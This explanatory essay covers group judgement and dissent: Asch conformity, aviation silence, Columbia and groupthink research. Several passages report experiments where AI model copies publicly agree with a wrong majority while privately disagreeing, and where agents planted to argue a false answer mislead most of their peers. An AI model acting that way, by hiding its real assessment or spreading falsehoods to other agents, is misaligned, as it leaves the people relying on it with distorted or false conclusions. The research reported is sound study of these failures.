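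Estimates of large quantities are often lopsided in another way, with a few guesses far too high. In Zurich, the median first guess for the number of assaults in Switzerland was 4,000 and the true figure was 9,272, but a few enormous guesses pushed the average to 135,051. Giving one member's view extra weight can reduce the effect of such errors, since that person probably did not make one of them. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that concentrated influence tended to help where the first estimates included extreme values and to hurt where they did not. They conclude that no pattern of influence is best for every task.

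Together, these replies refute the idea that people must never confer. They are less reassuring for a team in a crisis, because it does not know whether the truth lies above or below its average. Members who have converged cannot tell from their agreement whether they moved towards the truth or away from it, and the Zurich students grew more confident regardless.

### Researchers who share every result

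Estimating the number of murders is a one-off task, but people investigating a real problem also decide what evidence to collect next. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated a community of scientists who do this and share their results through a network. He found that the community was more reliable in some conditions when its members knew less about one another's results, and that there was a trade-off between reliability and speed.

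*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) builds on the model and describes it in terms of doctors choosing between an established treatment and a new one of uncertain value. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently seems better, then revises that belief using results from their own patients and from the doctors they are connected to. Only doctors who use the new treatment produce evidence about it.

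Suppose the old treatment works for 50% of patients and the new one for 51%. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment will work for fewer than half of them about 35% of the time, just by chance. If a few early trials go badly and every doctor hears about them, they may all abandon the new treatment. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake, and the doctors continue to agree on the worse treatment. If results spread slowly, some doctors will keep using the new treatment long enough to show that it is better.

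Researchers dispute how far this applies to real communities. *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) changed the model's settings and found that the benefit of fewer connections often disappeared. It calls reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), a blog post drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's account of the dispute, explains that the effect appears only on hard problems. In the treatment example, if the new treatment worked for 80% of patients, the chance of it failing for more than half the patients in a ten-patient trial would be less than 1%, so early bad luck would rarely mislead anyone. Zollman (2025) now holds that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe, because the effect of structure depends on the learning problem.

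The simulations show that sharing everything can lead open, honest and rational people into a lasting error, but they don't show how often this happens. A crisis team may face the hard version of the problem, with weak evidence and few trials. It also has less time than a scientific community, so the speed gained by sharing everything may be worth some loss of reliability.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

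People who want an independent check on their thinking can now put the same question to several AI models, but even models from different companies may make correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this using published answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

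| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. Planners would naturally choose the most accurate models available and so end up with those whose mistakes overlap most.

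Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, though. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would choose the same ones more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key would also add to the shared errors, because the best models would all be marked wrong for giving the same right answer. Expert models of accuracy have the same problem. Such mistakes might explain some of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

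Newer work converts the correlations into an effective number of judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models of the kind developers use to grade other models' output. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have made all nine wrong on less than one item. When the judges were either all right or all wrong, they were therefore wrong 15% of the time. In about half of the errors on those 51 items, the judges reported a contradiction where the answer key had none, which suggests a shared bias that adding judges would not remove.

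Correlations were lower in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where ten AI judges provided as much information as 3.51 independent ones. Using different models helped somewhat, as their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training. But changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the starting point did not eliminate the shared errors.

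All these figures come from questions with an answer key, whereas a planner is more likely to ask an open question, such as what could go wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. Their metaphors about time, for example, reportedly fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the two clusters did not hold up. They also objected that the original study used responses to unrelated requests as its comparison, since any two answers to the same question will have something in common. Some extra similarity remained after they corrected for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

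Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. A planning group could use this to get a longer list of possible dangers from its models. But variety in wording or examples would not guarantee that the models' errors were independent, and the list would still omit any danger that all the models overlook. If five planners each consulted a different model, and the models' errors correlated at 0.39 as they did in the panel of nine, the five answers would carry about as much information as two independent opinions.

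## How dissent goes unspoken, and when that decides the outcome

A group benefits from independent opinions only if it hears them, and members who disagree sometimes decide not to say so.

Suppose four of the seven people at a meeting doubt a plan, and the first two to speak support it. The third speaker has doubts, but she has heard only support, so she assumes that most people agree and that objecting would annoy her colleagues and change nothing. She says the plan looks fine. The fourth speaker, another doubter, has now heard three people back the plan and has even more reason to keep quiet. By the end, the chair counts seven people in favour, including the four who had doubts. Some of the doubters may come to believe in the plan after supporting it in public.

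### One person against a unanimous group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would go along with a majority that was plainly wrong. Each participant joined a group of people who posed as volunteers but worked for Asch. The experimenter showed everyone a line and asked which of three other lines was the same length. They answered aloud, and Asch arranged for the participant to answer after the others. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all chose the same wrong line.

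Judging the lines was easy. Of 37 people who did it alone, 35 made no errors, according to All About Psychology's *Would You Go Along With The Crowd*. When the rest of the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time, and roughly three-quarters did so at least once. The pressure was strong, but participants resisted it in most rounds.

When a single ally in the group gave the right answer, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5%, as Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) recount in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a study that adapts Asch's method to AI models. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) describes a variation in which the ally joined the majority after six rounds, and conformity rose again to about a third. At the meeting in the example, an objection from the third speaker would have given the other doubters an ally. By keeping quiet,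 she made it harder for them to speak up.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955), Asch reported that some participants went along with the group because they concluded that it was right, while others did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Only those who still trusted their own perception were withholding dissent.

The basic result has held up. FORRT's *Conformity*, a review of replications, includes Franzen and Mader's close repeat of the experiment in 2023. Their participants also gave the wrong answer about a third of the time, and paying them for correct answers reduced this only to 25%.

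Asch's participants judged something they could all see, among strangers of equal rank. At work, a colleague may know more, so deferring can be sensible, and someone who objects may risk their career.

### Silence in cockpits and operating theatres

For *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 crew members of a European airline how often they had spoken up about safety and why they had sometimes stayed silent. On average, they reported staying silent about half the time. *Speaking Up?* (2017), an aviation blog, reproduces the results by role, with scores for speaking up that run from 0 (never) to 100 (always):

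| Role | People | Speaking up | Commonest reason for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 261 | 87 | Damaging relationships (53%) |
| First officer | 334 | 31 | Damaging relationships (43%) |
| Purser (head of cabin crew) | 307 | 28 | Conflict between safety and efficiency (70%) |
| Flight attendant | 849 | 58 | Punishment (81%) |

Some of these reasons, such as punishment and damaged relationships, are about the harm that could follow from speaking up. But 51% of flight attendants and 33% of first officers also said that speaking up would have been futile. Promising not to punish people would do little to encourage someone who expects to be ignored.

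The first officers and pursers spoke up least, yet many warnings must pass through them. A first officer is often the only person watching the captain's decisions, and a purser connects the cabin with the cockpit. The figures come from memory and from a single airline. They do not show how many of the unspoken concerns were justified, or whether silence led to any accidents.

Accident records give more direct evidence of the consequences. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the NTSB had blamed the crew at least in part. It identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to notice or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named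 the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

Crews were especially likely to leave poor tactical decisions unchallenged. These accounted for 22% of the original errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones, and most were failures to act, such as a captain continuing a landing approach that he should have abandoned. The NTSB suggested that a first officer might hesitate to object because questioning a decision can seem like questioning the captain's authority, and because there is no clear moment to object when the error is a failure to act. The first officer can always wait a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will act.

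But the NTSB could not tell whether crew members had seen an error and kept quiet, which would be withheld dissent, or had missed it altogether. The review also covered only flights that ended badly, so it doesn't show how often crews catch errors by speaking up, or how often they stay silent and land safely.

Cockpit recordings are evidence against the idea that crews crash because nobody speaks up. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed transcripts of 172 accidents. In all but two, someone in the crew raised a concern about a hazard. One of the two exceptions was Air India 182, which was destroyed by a bomb. On Kalitta 808, a flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was flying too slowly, but the rest of the crew were looking for a strobe light near the runway, and the plane stalled and crashed.

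Noort and colleagues found that crews listened less to junior members than to captains, and that crews who responded poorly to concerns also raised fewer of them. The link was weak, explaining about 4% of the variation in speaking up, but it fits the survey's finding that people stay silent when they expect that raising a concern will achieve nothing.

The recordings and the NTSB review are compatible because a crew counts as having spoken up if anyone mentions any hazard, even if it is too late or a more serious error goes unchallenged. On one US Air Force flight, the co-pilot remarked on the number of birds and the captain agreed, but they had no time to respond before the crash. Transcripts also omit concerns that nobody voiced, but they do show that many crews needed to speak earlier or listen better, and that a rule requiring someone to say something would not have been enough.

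*Speaking Up Is Related to Better Team Performance in Simulated Anesthesia Inductions* (Kolbe, Burtscher and colleagues, 2012) compared speaking up with the quality of a team's work. It used a simulation like the one in the study by Burtscher and colleagues, again with 31 pairs of a nurse and a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and expert ratings of their work. During the simulation, minor problems arose, such as a slow heartbeat, and observers recorded how much time each person spent questioning, correcting or clarifying what the pair was doing.

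Nurse-resident pairs performed better when the nurse spoke up more, which explained 18% of the variation in performance. Residents' speaking up explained 19%, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance, so the study does not show that speaking up matters more for nurses. When one member of a pair spoke up, the other usually gave an explanation or changed the procedure. Kolbe and colleagues did not experimentally vary speaking up, so it may not have caused the better performance, and good pairs may simply talk more.

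### Columbia's missing pictures

On the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, engineers spoke up and then fell silent. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on launch film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. They hoped the US military could photograph the shuttle in orbit. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three requests for such pictures.

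The head of the group that studied launch film made the first request for pictures on 17 January. A manager at United Space Alliance, the company that operated the shuttle for NASA, made another on 21 January. The same day, a team of engineers assessing the damage agreed they needed pictures, and their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed an engineering manager to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

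NASA officials had begun talking to the Defense Department on 22 January about getting pictures when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped the effort. She had asked several colleagues who needed the pictures and found no one with a formal requirement, but she had not asked the engineers assessing the damage. When the engineers learned that NASA would not be seeking pictures, they thought their own request had been refused.

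Rocha then wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later told investigators that he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads. Other members of his team said that colleagues and managers might have ridiculed them for raising contrary views. On 24 January, a manager told Ham's team that the engineers' analysis showed no threat to the flight, and no one at the meeting discussed how uncertain that analysis was. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

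Ham's team heard no objection and treated the question as settled, but Rocha's unsent e-mail shows that he still disagreed. If someone had collected the engineers' private views before the meeting on 24 January, they would probably have found the disagreement. At least among the engineers, this was withheld dissent rather than joint fixation.

The engineers' silence was only part of the failure, because three requests for pictures had already failed. The board found that managers expected engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. The engineers couldn't get pictures without first making their case, which they needed the pictures to do. The board concluded that if NASA had discovered the damage early, it might have been able to send the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew, though at considerable risk.

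### How much silence a group can survive

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, by Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), models mathematically when a correct minority can win over a group. Members choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each has a private belief and makes a public statement, and in every round sees what several others said in the previous round.

A member who disagrees with the majority she sees will state the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. If she does, she comes to believe that answer with probability a. Members who state their own belief may reconsider it, with a probability that rises with the disagreement they see and reaches ρ when everyone they see disagrees. Those who reconsider reach the right answer with probability r.

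Now suppose that nearly everyone in a large group is wrong. Each member who states the right answer wins over ρr others on average, because some of those who see the statement reconsider. But that member is surrounded by people who disagree, and switches to the wrong answer with probability ρ(1 − r). The net gain from each member who speaks is therefore:

g = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

A member who stays silent wins over nobody and is lost with probability a. The minority grows if the gains from those who speak exceed the losses among those who don't:

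(1 − c)g > ca

Solving this for c gives the critical withholding rate, c*. The minority grows only if c is below it:

c* = g / (g + a)

If ρ is 1 and r is 0.8, then g is 0.6. With a = 0.5, c* is 0.55. If 100 members hold the right answer and 30% of them withhold it, the 70 who speak add a net 42 members to the minority, while 15 of the silent 30 are lost, leaving about 127. If 70% withhold it, the minority gains only 18 members and loses 35, leaving about 83, and it continues to shrink.

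The group can tolerate less silence when people are more likely to come to believe what they have said against their own view. With a = 0.9, c* falls to 0.4. In this model, silence does lasting damage only because some people change their minds in this way. If nobody did (a = 0), c* would be 1, and the minority could grow as long as some of its members spoke.

Speaking up doesn't always help, either. If r is 0.5 or less, reconsidering is no better than guessing, and the minority cannot grow even if everyone is honest. This could happen when the available evidence points to the wrong answer.

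The threshold appears only if each member sees at least three others, so it does not apply to pairs such as two pilots or a nurse and a resident. The model also assumes that the withholding rate stays constant throughout a discussion, but Asch's results suggest that among people the rate would fall sharply once one person dissented. A human group that starts above the threshold might therefore drop below it after a single objection, and the model would underestimate that objection's effect.

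Mansuri and colleagues have not fitted the model to human teams. That would require asking members for their private views before and after each round of discussion, and no one knows what values of g and a to expect in a cockpit or control room.

### Testing the threshold on teams of AI models

Researchers can ask AI models for a private answer as often as they like. Mansuri and colleagues ran discussions among copies of the same language model, repeating the experiment with nine models. In their main task, a hidden profile, five copies acted as a hiring panel. A shared briefing favoured the weaker of two candidates, but the panel's private notes taken together favoured the stronger one. In each of three rounds, every copy gave a public recommendation and could reveal one of its notes. The researchers also asked each copy for a private recommendation, which the others did not see.

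Some teams were told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, some got no extra instruction, and some were told that the team valued agreement. The last group withheld dissent most. Across models and instructions, the further the withholding rate rose above the critical rate, the less discussion improved on an initial vote.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, withheld dissent less than the others but still stayed above the threshold under all three instructions. When they stated the majority's answer, their private answer usually changed to match, so a was high and c* was low. Turning reasoning off generally lowered a, and it raised both net correction and the benefit of discussion in all six models tested this way. Reasoning models also tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, revealed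 more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

Calling this "withholding" may be misleading. The researchers counted a copy as withholding whenever it privately disagreed with the majority in one round and publicly agreed in the next, even if it had changed its mind in between. In most of these cases involving a reasoning model, the copy's private answer had already moved to the majority's side, and the visible evidence had also shifted that way. Some of what is modeled as adopting one's own words may therefore be ordinary persuasion by one-sided evidence. If so, an instruction to be honest would change little, and a team would do better to share more of the private notes.

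A further experiment tested cause and effect by controlling the public answers of four of the models. Replacing each copy's public answer with the majority's removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Replacing it with the copy's own private answer helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public as in private.

The benefit of discussion fell as expected on a second set of hidden profiles and on a set of medical diagnoses, but the pattern was unclear on questions that required combining several documents. Net correction was always negative on those questions, so the model predicted that no team could recover from a wrong majority, but some did. The model also underestimated recoveries on the other tasks. Teams often recovered because a member revealed a decisive fact, which the model misses because it tracks only opinions. The tests are good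 evidence that silence reduces the value of discussion in these AI teams, but weaker evidence for the exact threshold.

### AI models that follow their own group

An ally helped Asch's participants resist a wrong majority. Soffer and colleagues tested whether an ally also helps AI models, and whether it matters which group the other participants belong to. They showed 12 models questions along with the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. These participants were labelled as members of the model's own group or of another one. The groups were AI or human, the same or a different model family, or simply "blue" and "green".

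With no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the majority belonged to their own group and fell to 7.6% when it belonged to another. People showed a much larger effect in a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, where the corresponding figures were 32%, 58% and 8%.

An ally from the majority's group made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and an ally from the other group gave the right answer, conformity rose to 21.4%. These models seem to have treated the ally's answer partly as a sign of which side to take, so adding one dissenting copy to an AI team may not reduce conformity as an ally did in Asch's experiments with people.

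When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority halved to 6.7%, and most of the group effects disappeared. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning models adopt the majority's answer more readily. The tasks may explain the difference. Soffer and colleagues used questions a model could work out alone, so reasoning could expose the majority's error. In the hiring task, most copies lacked the evidence to find the right answer, and careful reasoning from a misleading briefing would support the wrong candidate.

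### Private answers that collapse

Withheld dissent makes a group look more united than it is. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in AI teams, where a false belief spread further than the conversation suggested. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some discussions, one or three copies had instructions to keep arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked the others for their private answers.

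Without a planted agent, only 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One planted agent raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three, the ordinary agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. In most of the other turns, they hedged or ignored the claim. The results changed little when the agents were asked for their own view, a check on whether they had only been summarising the discussion.

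Agents that still held the true answer rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns. Among agents that held the true answer before a round, 2.3% of those that corrected the claim held the false answer afterwards, compared with 39.7% of those that endorsed it. To rule out that agents had switched answers before speaking, Huang and colleagues looked only at those that spoke first in a round. The gap remained, at 1.8% against 27.8%.

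We would expect this pattern if agents come to believe what they say, but it does not prove that they do. An agent that was already wavering would be more likely both to endorse the claim and to give up the truth later. Testing this would require randomly assigning agents to endorse or correct the claim, then comparing their private answers.

Extra members gave little protection. An ordinary agent alone with one planted agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for ordinary agents in a group of ten on the same questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Once some ordinary agents had changed their answers, others became more likely to follow, and about 80% of the eventual damage occurred by the fourth round.

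## Groupthink: what Janis proposed and what the tests found

In the AI discussions, the false belief came from an agent planted to spread it. Irving Janis argued that a group of people can mislead itself without such an agent, because its members care more about staying united than about testing their plan. He introduced the term groupthink in 1971, choosing it to recall George Orwell's "doublethink", and developed the theory in books in 1972 and 1982.

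His theory is a chain of causes. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out its steps:

| Step | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A cohesive group; faults in the organisation (insulation from outsiders, a leader who promotes one view, no methodical procedure, members with similar backgrounds and beliefs); a stressful situation (a threat with little hope of a better plan than the leader's, or low self-esteem after failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma) |
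| Striving for agreement | Members want to agree more than they want to examine the alternatives |
| Eight symptoms | Illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; explaining away warnings; stereotyped views of opponents; pressure on dissenters; self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information |
| Seven defects | Considering too few alternatives; considering too few objectives; not re-examining the preferred plan; not re-examining rejected plans; poor search for information; biased use of it; no contingency plan |
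| Outcome | A low chance of success |

Janis thought that groupthink required at least moderate cohesion, but that cohesion alone would not cause it. Withheld dissent appears in his causal model as self-censorship, only one of eight symptoms. To diagnose groupthink, an analyst had to find nearly all of the symptoms, together with the antecedent conditions and the defects in decision-making.

### Two decisions about Cuba

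Janis's best-known comparison comes from John F. Kennedy's presidency. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy's advisers had approved the plan with little argument. One of them, Arthur Schlesinger, had given Kennedy his objections in writing but kept quiet in the meetings, and the president's brother Robert told Schlesinger to stop pressing the point. Janis interpreted Schlesinger's silence as self-censorship and considered Robert Kennedy a mindguard.

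In October 1962, Kennedy and many of the same advisers had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. This time they argued over several options, split into subgroups and consulted outside experts, and Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. They chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Because the advisers were largely the same, Janis could rule out incompetence as the explanation for the earlier failure. He credited the better result to the way they worked.

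The comparison is suggestive, but more than the procedure had changed. Kennedy had learned from a humiliating failure, and the danger of nuclear war gave everyone a reason to be careful. The missile crisis also may not be a clean example of good practice. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, describes how the psychologist Clark McCauley divided the crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's group first agreed quickly that it needed a tough military response, and McCauley classed that agreement as groupthink. Only then did the group consider carefully what the response should be.

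McCauley also checked each of Janis's cases for eight conditions that might lead to groupthink. He found five each in the Bay of Pigs decision and the careful choice of a blockade. He found only three in the failure to prepare for the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, which Janis attributed to groupthink, but four in the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe, which Janis considered a good decision. All the groups were cohesive, so cohesion could not explain why some decided badly and others well.

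According to McCauley, the groups also reached agreement in different ways. In the decisions to invade at the Bay of Pigs and to escalate the Vietnam War, some members agreed in public but not in private. In the other groupthink cases, members came to believe the group's view.

### Cohesion and leadership in the laboratory

Experiments can vary cohesion and leadership separately. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues describe an early one in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*. In 1977, Matie Flowers asked four-person teams to solve a troubled school's problems. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to push for their own solution and others to encourage discussion. She also gave each member facts that the others lacked, much as in a hidden profile, so that she could count how many the team shared. Teams with directive leaders proposed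 fewer solutions and shared fewer facts, but whether the members were friends made no difference.

In 1985, Carrie Leana gave teams of students 20 minutes to decide which employees a company should lay off. Some teams had worked together in class for 15 weeks, while others were strangers. Directive leaders again reduced the number of solutions that teams proposed and discussed. Their teams tended to accept the leader's choice, but members privately agreed with it less than members of other teams agreed with theirs. This looks more like withheld dissent than shared conviction. Contrary to Janis's prediction about cohesion, the strangers held back more information than the classmates.

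Other experiments have mostly failed to show that cohesion does harm. Esser reports a 1994 meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies that found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. The results hinted that cohesion might lead to worse decisions in large groups whose members were united by liking one another.

Turner and colleagues suspected that these experiments had never created the cohesion Janis meant, because the participants had little reason to think of themselves as a group. In their own experiment, they created cohesion by having some teams discuss what their members had in common and wear group labels. To create a threat, they told some teams that they would film the discussion and show it in training classes if the team did badly. Teams with both cohesion and threat made worse decisions than teams with only one, as Janis would expect, but teams with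 neither also did badly. In a later experiment, cohesive teams under threat made better decisions when they had an excuse for failing. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is an effort to protect the group's image.

This experiment is the best laboratory evidence that cohesion can contribute to bad decisions. But teams that were both cohesive and under threat did not show more of Janis's symptoms, and cohesive teams reported less self-censorship than others. The experiment therefore supports the link Janis proposed between cohesion and bad decisions, but does not show that his symptoms explain it.

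Directive leadership has the most consistent support of all Janis's conditions. Aldag and Fuller doubt that this finding reveals much, because a group whose leader promotes one view and discourages others will almost by definition consider few alternatives. Their objection is weaker for Flowers's experiment, which counted the facts that members mentioned. Members mentioned fewer facts under directive leaders, even though a leader can push a solution without stopping members from sharing what they know.

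It is also uncertain whether less disagreement leads to worse decisions. In a 1978 experiment by John Courtright, some cohesive teams were told to cooperate and examine few ideas. They voiced less disagreement than the other teams, but their solutions were no worse.

### Evidence from history

Students recruited for an experiment have little at stake, so Janis's supporters give more weight to studies of real decisions. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues carried out the most rigorous study of historical cases. They described ten decisions using a Q-sort, in which a judge sorts a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a case. The judges sorted the statements from the point of view of writers who had published accounts of the decisions. The researchers then compared each description with an ideal pattern for groupthink and others for careful decision-making.

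The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his own cases. The British government's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fitted groupthink, but the American missions to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia and the hostages in Iran did not. Writers who know that a decision failed may be too ready to describe the discussion behind it as poor. But this bias cannot explain all of the results, because the Iran mission failed and accounts of it still described a careful process.

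Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how strongly the steps of the chain were linked. Faults in organisation and procedure were strongly linked to striving for agreement, as was striving for agreement to the symptoms, and the symptoms to the defects. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to striving for agreement. Ten cases are very few for estimating so many links, but the weak result for cohesion agrees with the experiments.

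James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer counted the evidence for and against groupthink in a single case, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after take-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. They found 88 statements in the official investigation's report that bore on the conditions, symptoms or defects in Janis's theory. About twice as many indicated that a feature was present as indicated that it was absent. In the final 24 hours before the launch, this ratio rose and then stayed high.

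Aldag and Fuller argue that this rise may show only that the group was approaching a decision, since people tend to converge before they decide. They also point out that none of the 88 statements concerned cohesion, which Janis considered essential. Esser and Lindoerfer acknowledged that the defects might fit any theory of bad decision-making, because they had no comparison group. They could have made a comparison by counting the same kinds of statement before a successful launch.

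### Company teams in a crisis

Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams from five large corporations. Each team chose a crisis from the past year that had involved threat, surprise and time pressure. Members then rated six of Janis's eight symptoms, the quality of their decision-making and how well the team had resolved the crisis.

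If groupthink is a single syndrome, teams with one symptom should tend to have the others. Choi and Kim tested this with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions rises and falls together. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, but the six symptoms scored 0.25. They separated into two sets, which had opposite relationships with the team's reported performance:

| Set of symptoms | Correlation with poor decision-making | Correlation with performance |
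|---|---|---|
| Pressure on dissenters, explaining away contrary information, self-censorship | .44 | −.19 (not significant) |
| Belief in the group's morality, sense of unanimity, sense of invulnerability | −.41 | .47 |

Choi and Kim took the two scores in each correlation from different team members, so that one person's general impression of the team would be less likely to affect both. But all the members knew how the crisis had ended, and Choi and Kim acknowledge that success could have led members to remember more unity and confidence than there had been.

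The wording of the questions is another reason not to conclude that illusions help. Choi and Kim measured invulnerability by asking whether members were confident that they could produce high-quality solutions, and unanimity by asking whether everyone had completely agreed. A competent team with a good plan would answer yes to both without any illusions. The results show that confidence and agreement often go with success, as earlier studies of shared mental models also found, but they do not distinguish justified confidence from the unjustified confidence that worried Janis.

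They also don't show that suppressing dissent is harmless. With 30 teams, a correlation of −.19 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.5 to .2, so pressure on dissenters could have done considerable harm or none. That pressure correlated with poor decision-making at .44, which fits Janis's theory.

### What fiascoes alone cannot show

Most of the support for groupthink comes from decisions that researchers chose because they ended badly. Suppose that a researcher finds a united group with a strong leader behind 14 of 20 disasters. This seems to implicate such groups, but it depends on how many successful decisions they made. The table shows two invented worlds in which 200 groups made decisions and 20 of those decisions ended in disaster:

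| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters with a united, strongly led group | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Successes with a united, strongly led group | 126 of 180 | 54 of 180 |
| Risk of disaster for such groups | 14 of 140 (10%) | 14 of 68 (21%) |
| Risk of disaster for other groups | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 132 (5%) |

Unity and strong leadership are unrelated to disaster in World A, while in World B groups that have them run more than four times the risk. A researcher who studied only the 20 disasters would see the same evidence in both worlds.

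Janis included two successes, but he chose them because they were successes, and two cases cannot show how common the symptoms are when things go well. Knowing the result also affects how people judge a discussion. Aldag and Fuller cite a 1986 experiment in which people who heard that a group had done badly inferred that its members had worked together badly.

In 1987, Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth studied a better sample of 19 international crises that US presidents faced between 1947 and 1973, with both good and bad outcomes. The more of Janis's seven defects they found in the decision-making, the worse the result for American interests and the greater the increase in conflict. This supports the last step in Janis's theory, that defective decision-making leads to bad outcomes, although a group can show any of those defects without groupthink.

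*Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) compared the top teams of seven large American companies during a period of success and a period of failure. Failing teams resembled Janis's description of groupthink and successful teams resembled his description of careful decision-making, but the match was far from perfect, and other theories distinguished success from failure better. Successful teams were often cohesive, took risks and had strong, opinionated leaders, while some failing teams argued so much that they split into factions. Studying only the failures would not have shown that cohesion and strong leaders were also common in successful teams.

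### Three verdicts on the theory

Aldag and Fuller concluded that there was "little support for the full groupthink model". By 1993 nobody had tested all of it, and no study's results had entirely agreed with it. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that in 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in a role-playing experiment. The results significantly supported two predictions, but for seven others the relationship was significant in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so Park's experiment is evidence against parts of the theory, not just a failure to support it.

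Esser was more favourable. He thought there were too few studies to judge the theory, and he valued it for the research it had inspired. He also rejected the demand that every symptom be present, since some groups, for instance, have no enemy to stereotype. He suggested treating groupthink as a syndrome that becomes easier to recognise as more of its features appear. This approach, which Janis had ruled out, makes the theory harder to refute. If a few symptoms are enough, researchers must also show that those symptoms are less common in groups that decide well.

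The psychologist Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms occur in many ordinary groups, even without strong cohesion or a threat. This would explain why experiments that varied cohesion found so little. It also makes the symptoms less useful for explaining a disaster, because an investigator who looks for self-censorship or an illusion of unanimity will probably find some in any group.

On Baron's view, pressure to agree may be a real and common problem even if Janis was wrong about its causes. If so, Janis's concern would hold up better than Aldag and Fuller's criticism might suggest, and it would apply to ordinary committees as well as close-knit groups in a crisis.

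### When denial spreads because it is harmful

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Bénabou explains how collective delusion can arise without pressure to conform. In his model, everyone receives the same warning and privately decides whether to face it. Their choices affect one another because they share a project.

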